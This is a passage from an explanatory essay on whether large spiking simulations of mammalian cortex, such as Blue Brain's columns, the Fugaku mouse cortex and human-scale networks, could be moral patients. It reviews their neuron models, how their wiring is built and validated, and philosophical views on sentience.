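# Could today's large-scale simulations of mammalian brains have welfare?

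## What is a brain simulation, and what would make one a moral patient?

A brain simulation is a computer program that calculates the electrical activity of model neurons, and the signals they send each other, in small steps of simulated time. Neuroscientists build these programs to test ideas about how brain circuits work and what goes wrong in diseases such as epilepsy. The largest now cover big parts of a mammalian brain. In November 2025, researchers in Japan and at Seattle's Allen Institute presented a model of the whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, which they had run on the supercomputer Fugaku (GeekWire, 2025).

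A living mouse can suffer, and most people think this is a reason to treat it with some care. Could a program that reproduces part of a mouse's brain also suffer, or matter morally in some other way? The answer depends largely on what the program calculates, so we have to look at the neuroscience before the ethics.

### How a spiking network works

A neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. Other neurons act on it at contacts called synapses. Excitatory synapses raise the voltage, and inhibitory ones lower it. When the voltage rises past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse about a millisecond long that travels to other neurons.

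A spiking network is a model in which simulated neurons exchange such pulses. The spikes of any one neuron all look much the same, so the online textbook *Neuronal Dynamics*, in *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, treats the shape as carrying no information and reduces each spike to an event at a moment in time. The simplest neuron that works this way is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It is a point neuron, meaning that it has no shape and comes down to one or a few equations. The main one is

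τ · dV/dt = −(V − E) + R · I(t)

V is the membrane voltage, E its resting value, I the incoming current and R the resistance of the membrane. The time constant τ, about 10 milliseconds in a typical neuron, sets how fast a disturbance fades. The equation describes a capacitor with a leak. Incoming current charges the membrane, and the charge drains away until the voltage returns to rest. The equation doesn't produce spikes, so the modeller adds a rule that when V reaches the threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage.

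A computer advances the equation in steps of length Δt:

new V = V + (Δt/τ) · [−(V − E) + R · I]

Realistic numbers come from Lindqvist and Podobas (2024), in *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs*, who simulated a standard model of one square millimetre of sensory cortex. Their neurons rest at −65 millivolts (mV) and fire at −50 mV, with a time constant of 10 milliseconds and a step of 0.1 milliseconds. Δt/τ is therefore 0.01, and at every step the voltage loses a hundredth of its distance from rest. A typical excitatory spike adds about 0.15 mV and an inhibitory one subtracts about 0.6 mV. The full model spreads each input over a fraction of a millisecond, but treating it as an instant jump keeps the arithmetic short. Take a neuron that already stands at −50.40 mV:

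| Step | Spikes arriving | Change from input | Voltage after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | −50.55 mV |
| 2 | 3 excitatory | +0.45 mV | −50.24 mV |
| 3 | 4 excitatory, 1 inhibitory | 0 | −50.39 mV |
| 4 | 4 excitatory | +0.60 mV | −49.93 mV: the neuron fires |

Near the threshold, the leak lowers the voltage by about 0.15 mV per step, which is as much as one excitatory spike raises it. A neuron at rest would need a hundred excitatory spikes at once to fire. After a neuron fires, its voltage returns to −65 mV and stays there for 2 milliseconds, or twenty steps, during which incoming spikes don't change it. The neuron's spike reaches its targets after a delay, which averages 1.5 milliseconds for excitatory neurons.

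Three numbers describe the whole state of such a neuron at any moment: its voltage, its input current and the time left until its pause ends. A synapse has only a target, a strength and a delay. The neurons are wired according to a table of connection probabilities. In Lindqvist and Podobas's model, each of the 5,834 inhibitory neurons in the upper layers has a 7.55 percent chance of a connection with each of the 4,850 excitatory neurons in layer 5, which gives about two million synapses. Random spikes replace input from the rest of the brain, and each excitatory neuron in the upper layers receives around 12,800 of them a second.

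Most of the network is silent most of the time. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (Rhodes, Peres and colleagues, 2019) analysed a stretch of activity in which an average of about 25 of the same model's 77,169 neurons fired per step. Larger models reuse the same parts. *Full-density multi-scale account of structure and dynamics of macaque visual cortex* (Schmidt, Bakker and colleagues, 2015) adapted this circuit to each of 32 visual areas of the monkey brain and joined the adapted circuits into a network of 4.13 million neurons.

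### What a compartmental neuron adds

Most of a real neuron's input arrives on dendrites, which branch out from the cell body. A signal that lands far out on a branch reaches the body later and weaker than one that lands close by, and inputs on the same branch can affect each other on the way. A point neuron leaves out these effects because it has one voltage for the whole cell.

A compartmental neuron divides the tree into many connected segments, each with its own voltage. Current flows between neighbouring segments in proportion to the difference in their voltages. The membrane of a segment can contain ion channels, proteins that open or close as the voltage changes and let charged atoms such as sodium and potassium through. Each type of channel needs its own equations, but these equations can produce the spike, so the modeller no longer has to add it separately. A rising voltage opens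 sodium channels, and the inflow of sodium raises the voltage further. Then the sodium channels shut while potassium channels open and bring the voltage down again. *The scientific case for brain simulations* (Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues, 2019) traces the method to Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model of the squid's giant nerve fibre and to Wilfrid Rall's work on dendrites.

Einevoll and colleagues argue that a more detailed neuron model is not always more lifelike. When experimenters inject current into a real cell and record its spikes, a well-fitted point neuron reproduces the spikes very well, and which model to use depends on what the researcher wants to know. That criterion is hard to apply to questions about feeling, because nobody knows which details matter. Point neurons may be enough if feeling depends only on the pattern of spikes, but if it requires something that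 happens inside dendrites, a network of point neurons lacks it at any size.

### Some terms for larger models

The cortex is the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain. In a mouse, it contains only about 10 million of the brain's about 70 million neurons. A cortical column is a small cylinder of cortex that runs through all its layers. Modellers often treat the column as a repeating unit, and the square-millimetre circuit in the worked example models a single column.

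A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, traced from a real brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation*, report complete connectomes only for small animals such as the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest dense reconstruction from a mouse covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with around 120,000 neurons. Anyone who simulates a mammalian brain area therefore has to estimate most of the wiring statistically.

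Neuromodulation is the slow chemical control of many neurons at once, for example by dopamine or serotonin. In animals, it accompanies changes in mood, arousal and motivation. Zanichelli and colleagues find that most brain models still omit it.

The slowdown factor is the number of seconds a computer takes to simulate one second of brain activity. *Constructive community race* (2025), a paper on the column model as a benchmark for computing hardware, calls this ratio the "real-time factor".

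*Constructive community race* defines the factor so that a value above one means the simulation runs slower than the brain it models. The Fugaku run needed up to 32 seconds per simulated second. Rhodes and colleagues ran the column model at a factor of exactly one for twelve hours at a time, where earlier attempts had reached two or three. The factor measures only speed, and the same program passes through the same sequence of states at any speed.

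### Simulation and emulation

A simulation reproduces some outputs of a brain, by whatever means. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at a chosen level of detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in a 2008 roadmap for copying whole brains, and Zanichelli and colleagues keep it, though people often use the two words interchangeably.

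Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may copy the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent a plausible answer, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the structure of the brain that produced it.

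In practice the difference is a matter of degree along several dimensions, and Zanichelli and colleagues set out a scale for each. The lowest levels are random wiring, a single type of neuron, fixed synapses and no neuromodulation. The highest are an accurate connectome, diverse cell types, connections that grow and disappear, compartmental neurons and several interacting neuromodulators. The column model is well short of the top because it uses statistical wiring and point neurons. Its users also judge it by its outputs. Rhodes and colleagues, for example, checked their run by comparing its firing rates, spike irregularity and correlations between neurons with those from an established simulator.

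This matters for welfare because matching outputs are weak evidence of feeling. A recording of a scream matches the output of a person in pain, but nobody thinks the loudspeaker is in pain. An emulation would be a more serious case, but it reproduces a brain only down to a chosen level of detail, and feeling might depend on something below that level.

### Moral patients and sentience

A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog itself, while scratching a car wrongs at most its owner. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo et al., 2024) adds the closely related idea of a welfare subject, something that can be benefited or harmed. The paper is about AI systems, but its definitions fit any entity, including a simulated cortex.

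Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. This quality is called valence, and it is negative for pain and fear and positive for pleasure and hope. Sentience is narrower than consciousness, which covers any experience, including a neutral one such as seeing a grey wall.

Most writers tie moral status to sentience. They reason that if a being can suffer, its suffering matters to that being directly, so others have a reason not to cause it needlessly. Long and colleagues call this view "very plausible and widely accepted", and note that it doesn't give every sentient creature the same status as an adult human. Other writers start from interests or agency, and hold that a being with its own goals can matter even if it feels nothing. They disagree about how much agency that takes, such as whether the being must reflect rationally on its beliefs and desires or only act on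 them.

On another view, consciousness is enough for moral patienthood even without valence. The difficult case in that debate is a subject that passively experiences colour, with no pleasure and no desire. Such passive experience is close to the most that a simulated visual cortex could plausibly have. If the macaque model of Schmidt and colleagues had some visual experience, it is hard to see what would make that experience pleasant or unpleasant, because the model contains only vision-related areas of cortex. Without valence, the model would still not be a moral patient on the sentience view.

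The agency view doesn't obviously give these models moral status either. The mouse cortex simulated on Fugaku was in a resting state, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, and a resting cortex with no body has little to pursue. For simulations of this kind, sentience seems the more likely route to moral status, if there is one.

Sentience can't be proven even in many animals, so a category that doesn't require proof is useful. The philosopher Jonathan Birch introduced the term "sentience candidate" for a system whose sentience is a realistic possibility based on evidence, but isn't proven. We can imagine that a thermostat feels something, but it isn't a candidate unless there is evidence that it might.

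### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about simulated brains often go wrong because the two sides are answering different questions.

One question is whether software can feel at all. Long and colleagues ask whether consciousness requires living cells, or whether digital chips that play similar roles would be enough. Functionalists think chips would be enough, because they believe that having a mind depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. If they are wrong, no simulation on an ordinary computer feels anything, however good the model is.

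Whether these particular models have the right organisation is a separate question. A functionalist who is certain that a perfect emulation of a mouse would suffer can be equally certain that a column with random wiring does not. Settling the question means comparing what each model contains with what feeling seems to require.

There is also an ethical question about what to do if there is a small chance that a simulation can feel. Two people could agree that the chance is one in a thousand and still disagree about whether a laboratory should change anything, because they differ on how much evidence a duty of care requires.

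We can't answer any of these questions from the number of neurons, which announcements of new simulations tend to put first. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, with 100 trillion synapses. Every one is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the kind in the worked example. The program assigns neurons to each small block of the brain in proportion to its volume of grey matter on a scan, and draws the strengths and delays of the synapses from bell curves. Nothing that happens in the network changes its synapses, because the team judged the biological evidence too thin to model learning across a whole brain. The program can therefore regenerate a neuron's connections from a random seed each time the neuron fires, instead of storing them.

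About 70 billion of those neurons lie outside the cortex, in the cerebellum, the brainstem and other deep structures, so the total neuron count doesn't show how much of any given part is included. Ranking models by neuron count also ignores how detailed each neuron is. CerebroSim has more than 9,000 times as many neurons as the Fugaku mouse cortex, but each neuron in the mouse model has hundreds of compartments.

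The number of neurons in a simulation doesn't settle whether it can feel. Someone who thinks that only living tissue can feel will deny that a simulation feels, whether it has 86 neurons or 86 billion. A functionalist cares how the neurons are organised, and scrambling all 100 trillion connections in a human-scale simulation would leave the count unchanged. A laboratory would need a probability of feeling to decide whether to take precautions, and a neuron count doesn't provide one. Even among animals, the count is a poor guide to how much a creature matters. Elephants have an estimated 257 billion neurons, about three times the human number, but few people would conclude that an elephant's pain counts three times as much as a person's.

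## What have the cortical column simulations shown?

The best-known attempt to simulate mammalian cortex in fine detail is the Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL). The neuroscientist Henry Markram started it using the institute's new IBM Blue Gene supercomputer. Markram was known for his experiments on synapses, but had come to think that after another thirty years of them he still wouldn't know how the brain works. He wanted a computer model that combined the results of many laboratories, beginning with ion channels and working upwards.

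Waldrop reports in *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism* (2012) that the team had a single model neuron by the end of 2005, a column of about 10,000 neurons by 2008 and 100 connected columns by early 2012. Detailed column models already existed. Roger Traub and colleagues, for example, had simulated 3,560 compartmental neurons to study brain rhythms and epilepsy. According to *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience*, they regarded their work as an extremely preliminary step. Markram meant to simulate a whole human brain, and this ambition led to the European Union's Human Brain Project, which he co-led from 2013 until a change of leadership in 2015.

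Blue Brain mostly modelled rat cortex and never came close to simulating a human brain. *Community-based reconstruction and simulation of a full-scale model of the rat hippocampus* (Romani, Antonietti and colleagues, 2024) describes its full-scale model of part of the rat hippocampus, a structure important for memory. The project ended in December 2024, and a non-profit foundation, the Open Brain Institute, has continued to develop its models and software.

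### Building a column from incomplete data

In October 2015, the project published its first major result, *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues). The team modelled a piece of the cortex that receives touch signals from a rat's hind leg. The piece is about the size of a grain of sand, 0.29 cubic millimetres, and contains about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. Nobody had traced the wiring of such a piece, so the team measured samples and used rules to fill in the rest.

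The team started with cell types and shapes. They recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of brain from two-week-old rats, and injected a stain. The stain showed 2,052 of the cells clearly enough for experts to sort them by shape into 55 types. The team traced 1,009 of these cells in three dimensions. Slicing cuts off branches, so a program regrew the missing ends in the tracings. It then made variants of each cell by slightly changing the angles and lengths of its branches.

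Next, to place the cells, the team measured the thickness of each layer in six animals and counted neurons in stained tissue. They did their own count because published densities disagreed by a factor of two and were all too low to account for the number of synapses. The new count was about 109,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. A program filled a hexagonal prism with neurons at that density, with each cell type as common as it had been in the sample. For every position, it selected a cell shape whose branches would end up in the right layers.

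The wiring is almost entirely inferred. Once the branches were in place, axons came close enough to dendrites to form a synapse at about 638 million points. Real neurons form synapses at only a small share of such points, so the program first deleted some at random. It then disconnected pairs of neurons that touched at too few points, and removed further pairs until the spacing of synapses along the axons matched measurements. This left about one in seventeen of the original points.

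The team checked this result indirectly. They assumed that the free space left on the dendrites holds synapses from the rest of the brain, and estimated their number at 147 million. Adding the synapses inside the column gives 184 million, close to the 182 million found in a separate count with an electron microscope. But this also means that only a fifth of the synapses on these neurons come from within the column, and the simulation leaves out nearly all the others.

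The team then identified 11 firing patterns in recordings of more than 3,900 cells. An optimisation program distributed up to 13 classes of ion channel over each model cell and adjusted their densities until the model fired like the recorded cells. The team tested the model cells with stimuli it had not used for fitting and kept about 40 percent of them.

Synapses were harder to model, because the column has 1,941 kinds of connection, classified by the shapes of the two cells, and experimenters had measured the strength of very few. The published strengths also produced responses that were too weak. The team concluded that earlier experiments had underestimated the strengths, about threefold for excitatory connections and twofold for inhibitory ones, and raised them to match recordings from pairs of neurons. They gave each unmeasured kind of connection the average strength of its broader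 class. For ten kinds that the team had kept out of this procedure, the predicted responses correlated with the measured ones at 0.6, a moderate fit.

The paper says that its simulations reproduce experiments "without parameter tuning". The team did tune neurons and synapses to data from single cells and pairs of cells, but did not then adjust them to improve the behaviour of the whole network. When network behaviour matched an experiment, it was therefore a real test of the parts and the wiring rules.

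### What the 2015 model reproduced

The clearest success was predicting how calcium affects the network's activity. To make the network active, the team injected a steady current into every neuron. With the calcium around the cells set to 2 millimolar, the usual level in slice experiments, the network produced slow bursts about once a second, which started in layer 5 and spread to the other layers. When the team lowered the calcium to about half that, as in a living brain, the bursts stopped and the neurons fired irregularly, mostly out of sync with one another. They then made the same change in real slices on a grid of electrodes and saw the same switch.

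The model also suggests why this happens. Calcium affects how likely a synapse is to release its transmitter, and excitatory and inhibitory synapses differ in how sensitive they are to it. Lowering calcium from 2 to 1.3 millimolar shifted the balance between excitatory and inhibitory responses about 3.5-fold towards inhibition, which could then stop a burst from spreading. The switch appeared in all 42 versions of the column, including those based on measurements from individual rats, though the calcium level at which it happened differed slightly from rat to rat. Slow synchronous activity is also typical of deep sleep, but whether any pattern of activity is evidence about consciousness is a separate question.

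Touch signals reach the cortex through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The team added thalamic fibres to the model and imitated the flick of a whisker by sending one pulse down 60 of them at once. Most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and inhibitory neurons in layers 4 and 5 tended to fire first. Both results agree with recordings from anaesthetised adult rats, although fewer cells in the model became quieter after the flick. The model also contained "choristers", neurons that fire in step with the population, and "soloists", which don't. After a thalamic pulse, groups of three neurons repeatedly fired in the same precise order, as experimenters had seen in living rats.

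The team used the same parameters for all these comparisons, but they chose to run the model close to the switch, at around 1.25 millimolar. At 1.0 millimolar, which is within the range reported for living brains, the repeating triplets disappeared. Some of the match to living animals therefore depends on a setting that is higher than seems biologically necessary.

The model doesn't use these responses for anything. It has no body or task, and its activity doesn't lead to any action. Waldrop reports that Kevan Martin, a neuroscientist in Zurich, complained in 2012 that the simulated cortex had no input from sense organs, no output to other parts of the brain and almost no interesting behaviour. The 2015 version added thalamic fibres, but the rest of the complaint still applied. The model's synapses weaken and recover over fractions of a second during heavy use, but they undergo no lasting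 change, so the network is the same at the thousandth whisker flick as at the first. A burn could be represented only as more pulses in the same fibres, and no part of the network would register it as worse than a light touch. It is hard to find anything in this column that could give an experience valence.

### From one column to a whole region

Early in 2026 the group published a model about 140 times larger. It covers eight neighbouring areas of rat somatosensory cortex, the part that handles touch and body position, with 4.2 million compartmental neurons and 13.2 billion synapses. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* (Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues, 2026) describes the anatomy. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes the electrical behaviour and the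 experiments.

The first runs produced no activity because the neurons lacked input from the rest of the brain. Even at this size, the model is missing about two synapses for every one it includes. The team replaced the missing input with random, fluctuating signals injected into the cell bodies. They calibrated the strength of these signals separately for nine groups of neurons, until each group fired at a chosen fraction of the rate recorded in living rats. The team describes the resulting spontaneous activity as "in vivo-like", but its average firing rates are partly a result of this calibration.

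The responses to stimuli are a better test, because the team did not adjust the network's internal wiring or synapses to produce them. The team stimulated a few percent of the thalamic fibres, using spike times from recordings of real rats, and tried 72 combinations of settings on a block of seven columns. In 21 of these, the delays and decay of the response were close enough to the recordings to pass. In the best matches, neurons fired spontaneously at around 30 percent of the recorded rates, which agrees with an independent estimate of how much electrodes overstate firing rates.

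Some settings matched recordings from anaesthetised rats better, and others matched recordings from awake rats. The "awake" settings had higher firing rates and noisier outside input. These matches are useful to physiologists, but we shouldn't infer the model's state of mind from them, because the "awake" and "anaesthetised" settings differ only in the values of a few parameters.

The model is most useful for manipulations that no experimenter can perform. In one laboratory study, researchers used light to silence the excitatory neurons of layer 4 in rodents and found that neurons in layers 2 and 3 responded less when a whisker was stimulated. They could not tell whether layer 4 acts on these neurons directly or through inhibitory cells. Isbister and colleagues reproduced the result in the model, then cut only the direct connections and got almost the same reduction, which points to a direct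 effect.

The model also failed to reproduce one result from visual cortex. In the simulated version of the experiment, one class of inhibitory neuron did not show the robust tuning to contrast that the original study had found. When the team ran the full region with settings that had been stable in seven columns, the network was stable only below 30 percent of recorded firing rates. At 30 percent it produced bursts of activity, which the team notes may be characteristic of epilepsy.

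Synapses don't learn in these runs either, but the group has studied learning separately. Chindemi, Abdellah and colleagues (2022), in *A calcium-based plasticity model for predicting long-term potentiation and depression*, developed a rule in which the calcium entering a synapse determines whether the synapse becomes lastingly stronger or weaker. Ecker, Egas Santander and colleagues (2025), in *Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity*, applied plasticity to a large cortical network. Which synapses changed depended on which groups of neurons fired together, how synapses clustered along the dendrites, and how the network was connected. The network's responses to stimuli became more reliable and more specific. This is learning only in a thin sense, because the network changes without getting better at meeting any need. A rule of this kind depends on activity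 at the synapse and has no term for reward or punishment.

### Similar activity from much simpler neurons

The column of point neurons in the worked example above comes from a rival tradition. Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published it in 2014, a year before the Blue Brain column. Its roughly 77,000 neurons fall into eight populations, one excitatory and one inhibitory in each of four layers. It has more than twice as many neurons as the Blue Brain column, but each is far simpler. The model still reproduces basic features of cortical activity, including irregular, asynchronous firing at a plausible rate for each population.

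In 2014 the model took several minutes to simulate one second. Its use as a hardware benchmark set off a race to run it faster, which *Constructive community race* describes. Rhodes and colleagues ran it in real time in 2019, and by 2021 a single graphics card could simulate one second in 0.7 seconds. In 2023 a cluster of 35 reprogrammable chips did it in 0.05 seconds, twenty times faster than the brain tissue being modeled. That run used about two hundred times less energy per synaptic event than the least efficient run of 2018. If this model could feel, it would be alarming that anyone with a good gaming computer could run it day and night.

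The same work gives a reason to doubt that the activity means much, because the statistical checks that users of the benchmark apply to their runs are undemanding. Replacing all the individual synaptic strengths with the average for their population leaves the correlations unchanged. Only a full simulation has so far reproduced the complete spread of values across neurons, but a set of equations for the eight populations, with no individual neurons, can reproduce the averages and correlations of population activity. Nobody would think those equations have experiences, so a match at this level is very weak evidence that the model shares anything deeper with a cortex.

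The Allen Institute has directly tested how much the detail of simulated neurons matters. In 2020, Yazan Billeh and colleagues published a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons. They built two versions with identical wiring, one with compartmental neurons at its core and one with point neurons throughout, and presented visual stimuli to both through a simulated thalamus. The two versions had similar distributions of firing rates, so for the questions the team asked, using compartmental neurons made little difference, although they require much more computation.

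The Allen team's method also differs from Blue Brain's. As Isbister and colleagues point out, the Allen team delivered outside input through synapses on the dendrites, which is anatomically more realistic than injecting it into the cell body. But the Allen team also adjusted the strength of connections inside the network until the neurons fired at the recorded rates. The Blue Brain team's rule is to leave a synapse alone once they have fitted it to data from pairs of cells. A match in firing rates is therefore weaker evidence for the Allen model, because its builders tuned it to produce that match.

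| Model | Neurons | Type of neuron | What drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potjans and Diesmann, 2014 | 77,000 | point | random spikes or a constant current |
| Markram and colleagues, 2015 | 31,000 | compartmental | a steady current, plus pulses in thalamic fibres |
| Billeh and colleagues, 2020 | 230,000 | compartmental core, or point only | visual stimuli through a simulated thalamus |
| Isbister and colleagues, 2026 | 4.2 million | compartmental | calibrated noise, plus recorded thalamic spike times |

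### What would count as success?

Many neuroscientists were hostile to Blue Brain from early on. Some objected to its cost, and others thought a model with so much detail would be no easier to understand than the brain itself. When the 2015 paper came out, Chris Eliasmith, who had built a large brain model from much simpler neurons, said in Scientific American's *Supercomputer Simulates Rat Brain Fragment* that the model was far more complex than anything it reproduced. Markram answered that it was a first draft and would improve as experimenters supplied more details.

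The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung made a more basic objection before the 2015 model existed, in a book excerpt that Scientific American published as *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. In 2009 Markram had publicly called a competitor's simulation of a "cat-scale" brain a scam because its neurons were too crude. Seung thought this accusation cast doubt on Markram's own work too. Anyone can solve a huge number of equations and say the result is like a brain, he argued, so such claims need a test, and Blue Brain had no well-defined criterion of success. One could test a finished copy of a brain by whether it passes for the original, but that test doesn't work for a model that is far from finished.

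Seung also criticized the simulation's wiring. He wrote that Blue Brain followed Peters' rule, by which synapses form at random wherever axons and dendrites touch. Experimenters had already found violations of this rule, and any errors in the wiring will make the simulation wrong.

Later work partly supports Seung on the wiring. The program that wired the 2015 model selectively deleted most of the touch points, so the model did not follow the simple version of the rule. The deletions left more synapses per connected pair than chance would, and an electron microscope study of real cortex found the same tendency. But inhibitory neurons are more selective about their targets than the program allowed. Some mostly target the area around the cell body, and others mostly target other inhibitory neurons. Isbister and colleagues built a second version of their wiring with these preferences and compared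 it with the original. They had to recalibrate the outside input, after which responses to a whisker flick were stronger in layers 2 and 3, slightly weaker in layers 5 and 6, and slower everywhere. The original wiring had passed many tests despite getting these preferences wrong.

The fullest reply on the question of success came from ten researchers in the Human Brain Project, one of them from Blue Brain. Einevoll and colleagues argue that critics confuse the simulator with the model. A simulator is software that can run many models, and they compare it to calculus. Isaac Newton needed calculus to work out what his law of gravitation predicted for the planets, and he could have used the same mathematics to try another law if those predictions had failed. In the same way, each network is a hypothesis about how a piece of brain works, and the simulator is a tool for finding out what that hypothesis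 predicts. Researchers can then compare the models in what the paper calls a "biological imitation game", in which the model that best mimics experimental recordings leads until a better one comes along.

This is a good defence of the software, and nobody now has to justify writing a general-purpose simulator. It is a weaker defence of the models, which Seung was criticising. Einevoll and colleagues admit that it is unsettled whether a model should reproduce the exact timing of each neuron's spikes, only each neuron's firing rate, or just the average rate of a population. The answer depends on how one thinks the brain encodes information. They call the existing networks "plausible skeleton models" for further exploration.

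Seung's charge no longer fully holds, because the calcium experiment was a prediction that could have failed, and the 2026 paper states in advance how close a response must be to count as a match. But all of these tests check whether the model's electrical activity resembles that of cortex. Einevoll and colleagues make the only suggestion in the exchange about what a network can do, which is that a model might one day have to steer a robot realistically. None of the column models discussed here has had to do anything like that.

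## What did the whole-cortex and brain-scale simulations compute?

The column models cover at most a few neighbouring areas of cortex. Other groups have simulated a whole cortex, or networks with as many neurons as a human brain, and their most immediate obstacle has been computing power. Delivering spikes takes more work than updating point neurons. An update needs only the few numbers that describe that neuron, but each spike has to reach hundreds or thousands of other neurons, many of them stored in other processors' memory. Papers about these simulations therefore deal mostly with memory and communication between processors, and often cover the simulated activity in a few paragraphs.

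This makes the runs easy to misunderstand, because a headline about a simulated human brain may refer to four seconds of activity or to an estimate of how big a network would fit on a new machine.

### The race for neuron numbers

The mathematician Eugene Izhikevich reports that in 2005 he simulated one second of activity in 100 billion point neurons, roughly the number in a human brain, and that this took 50 days on a cluster of 27 processors. The simulation therefore ran more than four million times slower than real time.

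*Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) surveys the runs that followed. IBM's Almaden Research Center began with 8 million neurons, about as many as in a mouse's cortex, and connected them at random. By 2009 it had reached 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, with wiring based on the anatomy of cats. This was the "cat-scale" brain that Markram called a scam. It ran slower when the network was more active, at about 643 times slower than real time for every spike per second that the average neuron fired. In 2012 IBM simulated 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses, with wiring based on the macaque brain, 388 times slower than real time.

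Researchers in Japan used the K computer for a series of record runs. One network had 1.86 billion neurons and ran 2,481 times slower than real time. *CORTEX* (2024), a paper on a more recent simulator, classes this network as a "non-spatial" model, so its neurons had no positions in a brain. A later network on the same machine arranged 6 billion neurons in a layered sheet and ran 322 times slower than real time. The K computer also ran a model of the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, 416 times slower than real time. The cerebellum contains about 80 percent of the brain's neurons, but it is easier to simulate than this suggests because it has a regular structure and few synapses per neuron on average.

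Lu and colleagues dismiss the earlier billion-neuron networks as "simple homogeneous and toy in science". That is harsh, since many of these runs were meant to test computers and software, and did so. But it is fair to say that simulations had already reached a human number of neurons before anyone tried to match such a network to a human brain.

### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

The model that Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues ran on the supercomputer Fugaku comes closest to what Markram wanted. It covers 86 connected regions of the mouse cortex and has far fewer neurons than the networks above, but its neurons are compartmental. The title of the team's paper gives 9 million neurons, which the press announcements round up to almost ten million.

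The Allen Institute supplied the data from two of its public collections. The Cell Types Database holds recordings and tracings of individual neurons, and the Connectivity Atlas maps which regions send fibres to which. The atlas doesn't show which neurons each neuron connects to, so the 26 billion synapses, somewhat under 3,000 per neuron, are a statistical reconstruction rather than a copy of any mouse's wiring.

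A Japanese version of the announcement, the University of Electro-Communications' *世界で最も精緻な仮想脳シミュレーションの一つが脳研究のあり方を変えようとする* (2025), describes the cells in more detail. Current spreads through each neuron's branches and changes the calcium concentration inside it, and 15 types of ion channel open and close to produce the spikes. The developers of Neulite, the program that ran the model, call the neurons "perisomatic". In models of this type, the active channels are around the cell body, and the dendrites conduct current passively, like leaky cables. Each neuron has hundreds of compartments, but most of them only do this passive conduction. Real dendrites also have active channels, which can amplify inputs or produce local spikes, and passive dendrites can't do either.

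Feng and colleagues report that the full run used 145,728 of Fugaku's 158,976 nodes. Each simulated second took up to 32 seconds to compute, so simulating one minute of mouse cortex would occupy nearly the whole machine for up to about half an hour. Anton Arkhipov, who led the work at the Allen Institute, told GeekWire that even much smaller simulations with this much detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

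It is less clear what the network did in that time. The announcements describe a cortex at rest, with spontaneous activity and no task. They don't state how many seconds the team simulated, and they report no comparison between the activity and recordings from real mice. Isbister and colleagues did check their simulated rat cortex against recordings from real rats. The mouse simulation runs 32 times slower than biology, although the Allen Institute describes watching it as "like watching biology in real time".

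Arkhipov was more careful, telling GeekWire that the model does not represent sensory input in much detail and that getting a simulation to run does not prove it is complete or correct. He also said that a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit within Fugaku's computing capacity, but that researchers would need to collect much more data and do much more modelling to make the simulation realistic.

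### Thirty-two areas of macaque cortex

The macaque model of 32 vision-related areas is smaller than the mouse cortex model and uses point neurons, but it is better tested. It represents each area by one square millimetre of cortex at full thickness. Real areas can be many hundreds of times larger, so the model includes the whole network of visual areas but only a small sample of each. It has 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. That is nearly 5,900 synapses per neuron, about twice as many as in the mouse model. The builders based the connections between areas on studies in which anatomists injected tracers into macaque brains and followed the fibres.

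Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, used the model to test new software. They ran it in what they call its metastable state, in which activity varies considerably over time and reflects the resting activity of lightly anaesthetised monkeys. As with the "anaesthetised" settings of the rat model, the comparison covers only the statistics of the spikes, and the model contains no simulated anaesthetic.

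The model ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 graphics processors (GPUs), one per area. The speed varied between runs because the network's activity varied. The team could fit the whole model on eight newer GPUs. A model of this kind therefore needs only a small cluster, whereas the mouse cortex simulation needed most of a national supercomputer.

Researchers at the same German centre, Forschungszentrum Jülich, have built a similar model of one hemisphere of the human cortex. According to EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level*, it has 3.5 million neurons and 42 billion synapses. That is 12,000 synapses per neuron, which is closer to the biological figure than in any of the human-scale networks, though those have over 20,000 times as many neurons. When the researchers disturbed the network with a single spike, the effects spread through it almost as fast as the signal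 delays allowed.

### How Fudan University built its Digital Brain

The Digital Brain is the most ambitious attempt to match a human-scale network to an actual person. Lu, Du and colleagues, a team led from Fudan University in Shanghai, describe it in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2024). The network has 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and is modelled on the brain of the team's senior researcher, Jianfeng Feng.

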